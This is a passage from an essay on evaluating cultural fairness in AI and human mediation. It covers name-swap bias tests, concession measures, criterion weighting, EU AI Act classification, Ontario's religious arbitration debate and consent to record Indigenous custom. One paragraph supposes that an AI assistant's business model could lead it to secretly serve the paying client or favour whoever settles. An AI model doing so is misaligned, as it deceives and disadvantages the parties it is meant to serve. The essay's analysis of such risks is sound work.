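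Lind and colleagues ran into the first kind of problem when they measured neutrality with two questions, one about whether the facts were accurately represented and one about whether the issues came into the open. Coefficient alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to different questions rise and fall together, was 0.52 in Hong Kong and 0.61 and 0.76 in the other two samples. For two questions, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.35, 0.44 and 0.61. The Americans and Germans seem to have regarded openness as part of getting the facts right. The Chinese, who are said to prefer a less direct approach to disputes, may have seen less connection between the two.

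The same thing happened in Japan, and in both studies the researchers dropped the question about openness. That was reasonable, but it removed a point on which the cultures seemed to differ, before the researchers concluded that they were much alike. The problem arose even though the researchers had other speakers translate the questions back into English, which showed no substantial difference in meaning.

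Brockner and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the manager who does not consult the staff. Americans and Chinese students read the same description, but when asked whether this manager tried to involve them in decisions, the Americans gave an average of 1.60 out of five and the Chinese students 2.90. The materials were in English, which may explain some of the gap. The study's four questions about power distance also had an alpha of only 0.26 within each country, so they were a poor measure of any single belief. The later experiments used better questions.

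To give ratings from different communities a fixed point of comparison, an evaluator could have people in each community watch the same short recording of someone else's mediation and rate its fairness before rating their own mediator. If one community rates the recording a point higher than another does, its ratings of its own mediator are probably high too. The difference could come from politeness or from a different standard of fairness, so the evaluator would also have to ask some people to explain their ratings.

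### Testing an AI mediator

An AI system allows one test that no human mediator could take, because it can hear the same dispute a hundred times without remembering it. Suppose the neighbours in the quarrel over the maple were called Clark, who owns the tree, and Yilmaz, who wants $6,000 for new paving. A swap test would go as follows:

1. Write out both neighbours' accounts in full, so that nothing varies except what the evaluator changes.
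2. Give them to the mediator 50 times, since an LLM may answer the same text differently each time, and record what it proposes that the tree's owner should pay.
3. Exchange the names, so that Yilmaz owns the tree and Clark the drive, and run it 50 more times.
4. Compare the two averages.

Suppose the mediator proposes that the tree's owner pay $2,950 on average when the owner is called Clark and $3,250 when the owner is called Yilmaz. If the proposals in each set have a standard deviation of $500, the standard error of the difference is

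√(500²/50 + 500²/50) = $100

The $300 gap is three times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator would then repeat the test with other names and other disputes, because one pair of names may differ in more than nationality.

The same method works for roles that should not matter. An evaluator can swap which party complained first, or whose account the mediator reads first. Swapping a landlord and a tenant, however, would change their legal rights, so the proposed terms should change too.

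To compare languages, the evaluator needs four versions of the dispute: one with both accounts in English, one with both in Turkish, and two with one account in each language, with the languages swapped between the parties in the second. Bilingual readers should check that the demands and the anger are equally strong in each version. The evaluator can also include an English version translated into Turkish and back, to see how much translation alone changes the terms.

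A mediator could pass all these tests and still favour one tradition. If it never mentions an apology, it treats Clark and Yilmaz identically, but whichever of them wanted only money will do better. To detect this, the evaluator can put the same request for an apology into one party's account and then into the other's. The mediator should address the request both times.

#### Talk and concessions

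The next test uses records of real mediations. In a text chat, the evaluator can count each party's share of the words, how many questions the mediator asked each of them, and how many of each side's offers it passed on. A party's concession on money is the distance it moved as a share of the original gap:

Concession = |opening position − final terms| / |opening position − other side's opening position|

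If Yilmaz, who owns the drive, first demands $6,000, Clark offers nothing and they settle at $2,400, Yilmaz has conceded 60% of the gap between them and Clark 40%. But if Yilmaz had demanded $8,000 and settled for the same sum, he or she would have conceded 70%, so an inflated demand can make a party look generous. The evaluator should therefore also ask both parties privately, before the talks, what they would accept.

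A consistent gap over many cases in how much, say, native speakers and others speak would be a good reason to look further. A single uneven case shows little. For example, a family in a sulha lets notables do most of its talking. Abramson describes a hypothetical Japanese team that decides by consensus, which an American lawyer might mistake for bad faith. He suggests giving the team ample time to confer in private, and a word count would record nothing from the team during that time.

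#### The parties and their communities

Evaluators should question each side separately, since few people will criticise a mediator in front of an opponent who liked the result. They can ask whether the mediator listened and whether the person would accept the same mediator if the sides were reversed.

Asking the community whether the mediator was fair is harder. If the evaluator speaks only to elders, their approval may mean little to the women and younger men who have to live with the agreement. In the Acholi case at Pajule, nobody had consulted the dead man's sister. The parties may also want the terms to stay private, and the evaluator would then need their permission to show them to anyone else. Even with permission, people who saw only the terms could judge the outcome but not the mediator's conduct.

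#### One year later

A settlement that pleases everyone at first may not last. Pruitt and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, recorded 73 sessions at a community mediation centre in Buffalo, New York, and interviewed the parties straight afterwards and again four to eight months later. The parties reached agreement in 63 cases, according to Resolution Systems Institute's *Mediation of Interpersonal Disputes*. The study found no detectable relationship between how well an agreement solved the immediate problem and its long-term success. Lind and colleagues cite it as evidence that people are more likely to keep an agreement if they thought the procedure was fair. Most tests of AI mediators grade only the terms when the parties settle, so they could miss what makes an agreement last.

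After a year, the evaluator would check whether the money has been paid, whether either party has gone to court or the police, and whether they greet each other. The review of fairness research describes a Korean model of workplace conflict that ends with an evening of singing and drinking to mend the relationship. According to the review, Western models typically have no criteria for what happens after a settlement.

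Following up only the people who settled would make any mediator look better than it is. A study of divorce and custody cases summarised by Resolution Systems Institute used a better design. It made families eligible for mediation at random, so researchers could compare everyone who had the opportunity with everyone who did not, including on compliance and relationships. A court could test an AI mediator in the same way. It should also report how many people it could not reach after a year, because those who have moved away or refuse to talk may be the ones whose agreements failed. Even full compliance does not prove that an agreement was fair, since a frightened party may comply with a bad one.

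### When the weights decide

Suppose an evaluator has done all this for two mediators and scored each from one to five. Mediator X is an AI system that hears both sides equally and never takes a position. Mediator Y is a respected elder who brings in both families and is related to one of them.

| Criterion | Mediator X | Mediator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 5 | 3 |
| Voice | 5 | 3 |
| Relationship repair | 2 | 5 |
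| Community acceptance | 2 | 5 |
| Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Total with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

X's first total is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.4. Reversing the weights reverses the ranking, even though nobody disputes the scores. The two mediators tie at 3.8 when neutrality and voice each get 30% of the weight.

Giving the criteria equal weights is also a choice. With each criterion at 0.25, Y scores 4.0 and X scores 3.5. Adding a third criterion about procedure, such as whether both sides understood the rules, would shift the result back towards X if X did well on it. A measure like the one in CC-MEDIATION, which scores only movement towards accepting cultural differences, gives everything else a weight of zero.

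The totals also depend on measurement invariance, meaning that different communities use the rating scale in the same way. If Y's community had added a point to its ratings of repair and acceptance out of politeness, both true scores would be 4, and equal weights would give a tie at 3.5. Because a total hides both problems, an evaluator should publish the four scores separately so readers can see how the ranking changes with the weights.

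### Three answers

One answer is to apply the same criteria everywhere. Lind and colleagues found that voice, respect, trust and neutrality were all tied to fairness in every country they studied, which is respectable evidence for this approach. Common criteria also let people compare mediators, and they protect a party whose own community would not have let her speak.

The best objection is that researchers chose the criteria before asking anyone. Their questionnaires had no questions about whether the procedure had mended the relationship or satisfied the relatives, so the researchers could not find out whether some people count these as part of fairness. In the first study, the criteria explained about half of the variation in fairness ratings, so other criteria could account for much of the rest. The agreement is also abstract. An evaluator who has to specify what respect looks like,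 including whether it allows interruptions, will build some tradition's manners into the test.

Another answer is to judge each mediator by the standards of the tradition they work in. A notable in the Galilee would have to satisfy Galilean families, and an American mediator would have to satisfy people who expect a neutral stranger. Abramson similarly recommends that parties to a cross-cultural dispute choose a mediator whose approach fits what they are used to, though he thinks this may be needed only until mediation practices around the world become more alike. The review also describes research in which Kurdish and Lebanese immigrants in Germany regarded religion and tradition as more legitimate guides to resolving conflict than Germans did, and state law as less so. Judging their mediators by German expectations alone would leave out much of what the immigrants care about.

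But people who have learned to expect little may call poor treatment fair, which is the strongest reason not to leave the assessment to local standards. The review cites a classic study of Black American soldiers in the 1940s. Those stationed in the South were treated worse than those in the North but were happier, because they compared themselves with Black civilians nearby. A wife who has never seen a woman speak before the elders may likewise give a high rating to a hearing in which she did not speak.

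Those standards also change, and not everyone in a tradition shares them. *Voice or Consistency* notes that power distance varies within countries as well as between them. Local employees of foreign joint ventures in China at first did not think it unfair that expatriate managers were paid much more. When researchers repeated the survey three years later, many more local employees had worked closely with expatriates, and they were much more likely to think the pay gap unfair. This answer also leaves open whose standards apply when the parties come from two traditions.

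The remaining answer combines a shared minimum with local additions. Every mediator would have to give each party a real chance to be heard, treat both with respect, disclose any ties, and propose the same terms if only the parties' names were changed. A community could then add its own requirements, such as a public apology or the consent of both families. The minimum would allow mediators to have ties, so an insider could meet it, and it would let parties have someone else speak for them.

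Critics can reply that any minimum standard is either too weak to exclude anyone or strong enough to impose one tradition on the rest. The two mediators illustrate this problem. A minimum score of 3 on all four criteria would exclude X, while a minimum of 4 on neutrality would exclude Y. Requiring each party to be free to refuse without pressure would exclude many sulhas.

This objection is serious, but it applies to some requirements less than others. People in every country tested so far have connected a chance to be heard with fairness, even where they minded less about not getting one. A minimum standard based on that chance therefore has better support than one based on the mediator's distance from the parties, which Nicaraguans and Americans judge in opposite ways. This makes the third answer, a short minimum with separate scores for everything else, the most defensible. The minimum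 would have to remain provisional, because the studies behind it mostly asked students and employees in a few countries, and none included Acholi, Navajo or Pashtun disputants.

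## Who should choose the model, and within what limits?

A short minimum standard leaves most of a mediator's procedure open, so someone still has to choose the rest. Suppose the children dividing the hypothetical $600,000 estate are Muslim. The elder son wants an imam to help them settle it under Islamic law, while the daughter wants an interest-based mediator who starts from their father's will. She would get $120,000 under Islamic law and $200,000 under the will, so the choice of procedure could cost her $80,000 even before the siblings discuss the shop or the flat.

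### Four designs

The simplest AI mediator uses one fixed model for everybody, as amica does. Critics can study it, both sides know what to expect, and neither can pick a procedure for its likely result. But the developer, who knows nothing of the siblings' disagreement, has already decided it for them. Anyone who dislikes the model can refuse to take part, but that is little help if there is no other service. This matters in a dispute over an inheritance, but hardly at all in one over a $180 shawl.

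A developer could instead offer the parties a menu of procedures. Frank Sander's multi-door courthouse also offered several procedures, but the court would choose among them. If the parties choose, the system needs a rule for when they disagree. If the default is interest-based mediation, for example, the daughter can get it by rejecting everything else. A better rule would borrow from automated negotiation. Each sibling privately marks every procedure he or she could accept, and the program reveals only those that all three marked. The elder son might accept an imam alone or an imam sitting with a lawyer, and the daughter a lawyer alone or the same pair. If the younger son could also accept the pair, they would get it without anyone having to back down in front of the others. If the three had no procedure in common, there would be no mediation, which is the right result for a process that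 depends on consent.

A menu also needs accurate labels. "Islamic mediation" could mean several things, since Sunni and Twelver Shia jurists disagree about bequests to heirs. Before the daughter marks an option, she should see how it would probably affect her share.

In *Preparing for Peace* (1995), Lederach proposed a way to do without a menu, contrasting an "elicitive" approach with teaching a ready-made method. The Program on Negotiation explains that elicitive trainers first immerse themselves in the local culture. Participants then describe how people around them already handle conflict, name what they notice, judge which parts help and which do harm, adapt the method and try it out. In Costa Rica, Lederach noticed that people called a conflict an *enredo*, a tangle like that of a fishing net. Someone who thinks of a quarrel this way will want to loosen it patiently and keep the net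 whole, rather than solve a problem. PBI France, part of the non-profit Peace Brigades International, describes 2004 workshops on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi in which participants built their own models and the facilitator acted only as a catalyst.

An LLM could try something similar by asking each sibling who settled the family's last quarrel, who had to be in the room and what would make a result worthless, then drafting a procedure for them to correct. The Habermas Machine's cycle of drafts and criticisms would suit this task. But Lederach was training groups who could design a method calmly, whereas the siblings are already in a dispute and know which answers would help them. The brothers could also outvote their sister on the procedure. The questions also carry assumptions, since "What do you need?" invites a different answer from "What do you owe one another?" Bryant and Taylor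 (2020), in *Some Reflections on Elicitive Approaches to Peace Studies in Higher Education*, describe the elicitive approach as slowly gaining popularity, but that isn't evidence that its settlements last.

In the fourth design, a human mediator from the tradition leads, and AI translates, takes notes and does the arithmetic. This keeps what a machine lacks, such as an elder's standing or a religious office. It also keeps the tradition's faults, including the exclusion of women by some elders. Parties who want different models can have two mediators, one from each tradition, if the two can work together.

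| Design | Who chooses the procedure | What happens if the parties want different ones | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | The developer | One side gives way or leaves | It may suit only one side |
| Menu | The parties | They use an option all can accept, or a default | Labels mislead, and relatives may press for one option |
| Elicitive | The parties, with a facilitator | They first negotiate a procedure | It is slow, and the stronger side may dominate |
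| Human mediator with AI | The mediator, whom the parties accept | Two mediators work together | It costs more, and the mediators may disagree |

### Whose values should an assistant put first?

*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) studied the fourth design through interviews with 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, who had practised for 13.6 years on average. Sixteen of the 21 were interested in an AI co-mediator that would help without taking over. One said that drafting a complex agreement could take seven hours. Another had watched an AI system suggest a settlement figure, which anchored the negotiation and stalled it.

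The researchers then imagined AI assistants for three difficult cases from the interviews. In one, a mediator called Caleb was working with Central American and Armenian students who kept fighting at school. He brought in a junior colleague, Jose, who shared the Central American students' language and background. Jose chatted with them in Spanish slang, got caught up in the emotion and began telling students they had done wrong. The Armenian students withdrew, and the mediation stalled.

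The imagined assistant would hold the two mediators to a plan they had agreed beforehand and alert them privately if they strayed from it. It would have flagged Jose's slang, and Caleb would presumably have been glad, since he thought Jose had ruined the mediation's neutrality. But the researchers also call the slang a necessary improvisation to build rapport. They had only Caleb's account, so it is hard to know who was right. For a Navajo peacemaker, telling young people they had done wrong would be part of the job.

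An assistant has to rank the values of the lead mediator, the co-mediator, the parties, the host institution and the client who pays, a problem Garcia Ayala and colleagues call the "prioritization challenge". Any ranking will disappoint someone. The business model may determine the ranking without anyone noticing. A company paid per agreement has a reason to favour whoever is most willing to settle, and one that relies on mediators' ratings has a reason to agree with mediators.

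Another case involves a divorce mediator, Ana, who sometimes accepts couples despite signs of violence. Some of her clients knowingly give up legal rights because they want to leave the marriage quickly. An assistant that stopped every risky mediation would take that option away from them, but one that missed the danger could be worse. The researchers cite existing screening tools that detect as few as 30% of partner violence cases.

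The researchers don't settle the ranking, and they have not built or tested the assistants. They suggest giving an assistant narrower jobs, such as finding any evidence of coercion in a session and leaving the judgement to the mediator. That would help, though someone must still decide what counts as coercion. The parties could at least read and accept the assistant's instructions before the session, which would make it harder for the assistant to secretly serve the paying client. The school, the parties and both mediators would still want different things, but they could all see the instructions they were arguing about.

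### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems, which must meet standards of accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including helping a court to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to the facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits the uses in alternative dispute resolution to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. It also requires final judicial decisions to remain human-driven.

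The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this test to particular cases. The table applies the draft to some of the systems and disputes described earlier, assuming EU law covered them.

| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Analysing a case and drafting an arbitrator's award | Yes |
| Weighing facts and law in a consumer scheme that binds only the trader | Yes |
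| Mediating between Marsh and Dunn, who sign a voluntary agreement | No |
| The same mediation, if a court then makes the agreement enforceable | Unclear; it depends on national law |
| Advising one spouse or that spouse's lawyer | No |

A system's classification depends only on its intended purpose, so adding a human supervisor does not change it. An AI system that mediates alone may therefore escape duties that apply to one assisting a human arbitrator. The rationale is that people can refuse a mediator's proposal but not an arbitrator's award. This is reasonable for two neighbours with equal power, but weaker when one party is a spouse too frightened to refuse. Once signed, a settlement is also usually a contract, so the other side can sue if it is broken.

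The test also fits some traditions badly. The Commission describes dispute resolution bodies as impartial, and its examples are mostly institutions such as arbitration and mediation centres. A village elder who uses an AI tool might not count as such a body. Separately, the Act lists emotion recognition from a person's voice or face as high-risk. This could cover an AI mediator used to detect fear in someone's voice, even if its settlements had no legal force.

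None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days before. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one as published. The Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026). Since August 2026, however, the Act has required most AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI.

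Sixteen arbitration institutions have written to the Commission asking it to apply the high-risk duties to AI that a tribunal uses in deciding a case, and to exempt the institutions' administrative software. The SCC Arbitration Institute (2026), one of the sixteen, argues that institutions do not decide disputes and use AI only for administration. That is a fair point about scheduling software, but the American Arbitration Association also signed the letter, and its AI arbitrator analyses the arguments and drafts the award. The duties would still apply to that system under the test the letter proposes.

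The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) adds a safeguard for consumer disputes. A dispute resolution body that automates part of its decision-making must tell the parties in advance, and they may ask a qualified person to review the outcome. The rule also covers bodies that only propose a solution. Member states must apply it from 20 September 2028.

### Professional rules and enforcement abroad

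Professional guidelines mostly address people who use AI as a tool. In 2024 the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center published guidelines that forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate to AI. In 2025 the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators published a guideline that holds arbitrators responsible for the whole award, however they used AI, and encourages them to consult the parties. For mediation, Garcia Ayala and colleagues note that draft guidelines on generative AI exist but that nobody enforces them yet. The Family Mediation Council's guidance for England and Wales, described earlier, is also written for human mediators. Professional bodies can discipline members who misuse AI, but they have no such power over an AI mediator working alone.

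International businesses have a further reason to keep a person involved. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a United Nations treaty in force since 2020, lets a party ask the courts of a member country to enforce a commercial settlement reached through mediation abroad. Its definition of mediation requires the help of a "third person or persons". If the American importer and the Turkish supplier settled through an AI mediator alone, either could later resist enforcement by arguing that no third person had taken part. A court might interpret the phrase to include an AI, but few companies would want to pay to litigate the question.

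The party seeking enforcement must also show that the agreement came from mediation. The mediator's signature or a statement from the institution that ran the process is enough, and courts can accept other evidence. A court may refuse to enforce the agreement if the mediator seriously breached the applicable standards or hid ties that cast doubt on their impartiality, and the breach or concealment led the other party to sign. An insider mediator can therefore qualify by disclosing the ties. An AI mediator whose developer has a contract with one side might also qualify by disclosing it, but it is unclear which professional standards would apply.

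The treaty excludes consumer, family, inheritance and employment disputes. The three siblings could not use it, and neither could Rao.

### Consent under pressure in Ontario

Ontario's Arbitration Act of 1991 let people choose their arbitrator and the law the arbitrator would apply. Some Jewish and Christian groups used it for family disputes with little public attention. In 2003 Syed Mumtaz Ali, a retired lawyer, announced an Islamic Institute of Civil Justice that would arbitrate among Muslims under religious law and issue awards that the courts could enforce.

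The Canadian Council of Muslim Women and other opponents argued that many women could not freely refuse. A recent immigrant might speak little English, depend on her husband's relatives and not know her rights under Canadian law. If her imam told her that a good Muslim would use the tribunal, her signature would be weak evidence of consent. Supporters answered that adults may arrange their own affairs, and that it was insulting to assume that religious women could not decide for themselves. They also asked why Muslims should lose an option that Jews and Christians already had.

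The government asked Marion Boyd, a former attorney general, to review the law. In December 2004 she recommended that religious arbitration continue with safeguards, such as independent legal advice, written explanations of the religious rules and screening for violence. She had found no evidence that arbitration systematically discriminated against women, but arbitration was private and nobody kept systematic records, so much unfairness could have gone unnoticed.

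Premier Dalton McGuinty rejected her main recommendation in September 2005 and promised one law for all Ontarians. A 2006 statute made family arbitration binding only if the arbitrator applied Canadian law, and it required each side to have independent legal advice. People could still ask a religious authority for a ruling, but no court would enforce it.

The ban removed the state's support for such rulings but not the pressure from relatives and clergy. A woman who obeyed an unofficial ruling out of fear now did so without the lawyer Boyd would have given her. But she could also go to court and ignore the ruling, which may have helped her more than a lawyer's advice with her husband's relatives in the room.

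The ban also largely did not affect mediation. A couple in Ontario can still sign a separation agreement based on religious principles, but a court can set it aside if one of them hid significant assets or did not understand it. A court can also set aside a settlement if one spouse used the power to block the other's religious remarriage as leverage, such as when a husband demands the house in exchange for a *get*.

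An AI mediator that offered a religious option would face Ontario's problem even with no imam involved. Letting people choose privately helps only if the others cannot work out what each person chose. If a husband selects the religious option and the program then reports no overlap, he knows that his wife refused it. A service could give her some protection by declining some cases without giving a reason, but this would not help if relatives were watching her screen.

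### Dividing authority between state and community

Before the Ontario dispute, the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar had looked for an arrangement that would not make women choose between their culture and their rights. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) she proposed "transformative accommodation", which has three rules:

- Authority is split by "sub-matter". In a divorce, for example, a religious body could decide whether the couple are free to remarry under its law, while the state divides the property.
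- Neither the state nor the community may control the whole dispute.
- Members can turn to the other authority at agreed points if the first fails to give them a remedy.

Shachar expects the third rule to change how communities behave. If women can move part of their case elsewhere, religious leaders who want to keep them have a reason to treat them better.

In the siblings' case, state law would settle who owns what, and the daughter would keep the $200,000 left to her in the will. The imam would advise the brothers on their religious duties, and could tell them to regard the extra $80,000 as a gift to her. This works well if the brothers are willing to give. If the elder son insists on his Quranic share, state law prevails, and he could reasonably say that his community had little authority.

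Some critics think the proposal gives communities too much authority. The political theorist Seyla Benhabib has questioned whether divided jurisdiction is compatible with equal citizenship, since people's rights could depend on their group. Official recognition may also strengthen whichever leaders the state chooses to deal with, as critics of the Acholi chiefs' organisation in Uganda have argued. Religious critics, by contrast, object that a plan meant to transform their law does not really accommodate it.

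The most practical objection is that sub-matters do not stay separate. The get remains a bargaining chip whichever court divides the house. Turning to the state is also harder for a woman whose relatives look after her children and own the flat upstairs. Shachar answers that a woman with a difficult alternative is still better off than one with none. That is convincing, but her prediction about religious leaders depends on women using the alternative often enough for the leaders to notice.

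An AI mediator could still follow this split. It could help settle financial questions under state law, refer questions of religious status to a religious authority entitled to decide them, and refuse to let either side trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

### Who may consent to the recording of custom?

Developers need to know how a customary procedure works before they can offer it, so they might record hundreds of sessions and train a model on them. They would usually ask only the people in the room for consent. But if a Navajo peacemaker tells two quarrelling cousins a story about the Holy People, the cousins can consent only to the use of their own words, because the story also belongs to many other people. Navajo custom also reserves some stories for winter, and a chatbot would tell them in other seasons unless it was trained not to.

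The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, start with the community's interests. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A company that followed the principles when recording Navajo peacemaking would have to show how the Navajo would benefit, let them decide how the recordings are used, answer to them for the results, and put their rights and wellbeing first at every stage. The principles are not law, but a community can write them into a contract.

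Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows how this can work. It collected hundreds of hours of spoken Māori from volunteers and built its own speech recognition tools. It declined to give outside companies the recordings and adopted a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that lets others use the data only in ways that benefit Māori.

It is harder to say who can consent on a community's behalf. Ker Kwaro Acholi could sign for the Acholi, but its authority is disputed. A mediator built only from recordings of chiefs would reflect only their version of *mato oput*. Getting separate consent from women, younger people and former disputants would take longer, and some of them might refuse. The disputants also need their own veto, because a community's approval does not entitle anyone to publish a family's account of a killing.

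People should be able to withdraw consent, which is difficult once a model has been trained on their recordings. Developers can make it easier by keeping the recordings out of training and storing them in a separate collection that the model searches. The community could then delete a story, or close part of the collection until winter. This would not help with accounts that are already public. *Roco Wat I Acoli* has been online for years, and the Acholi who explained the ritual in 2005 agreed to talk to researchers long before anyone could have asked them about using their accounts in a chatbot.
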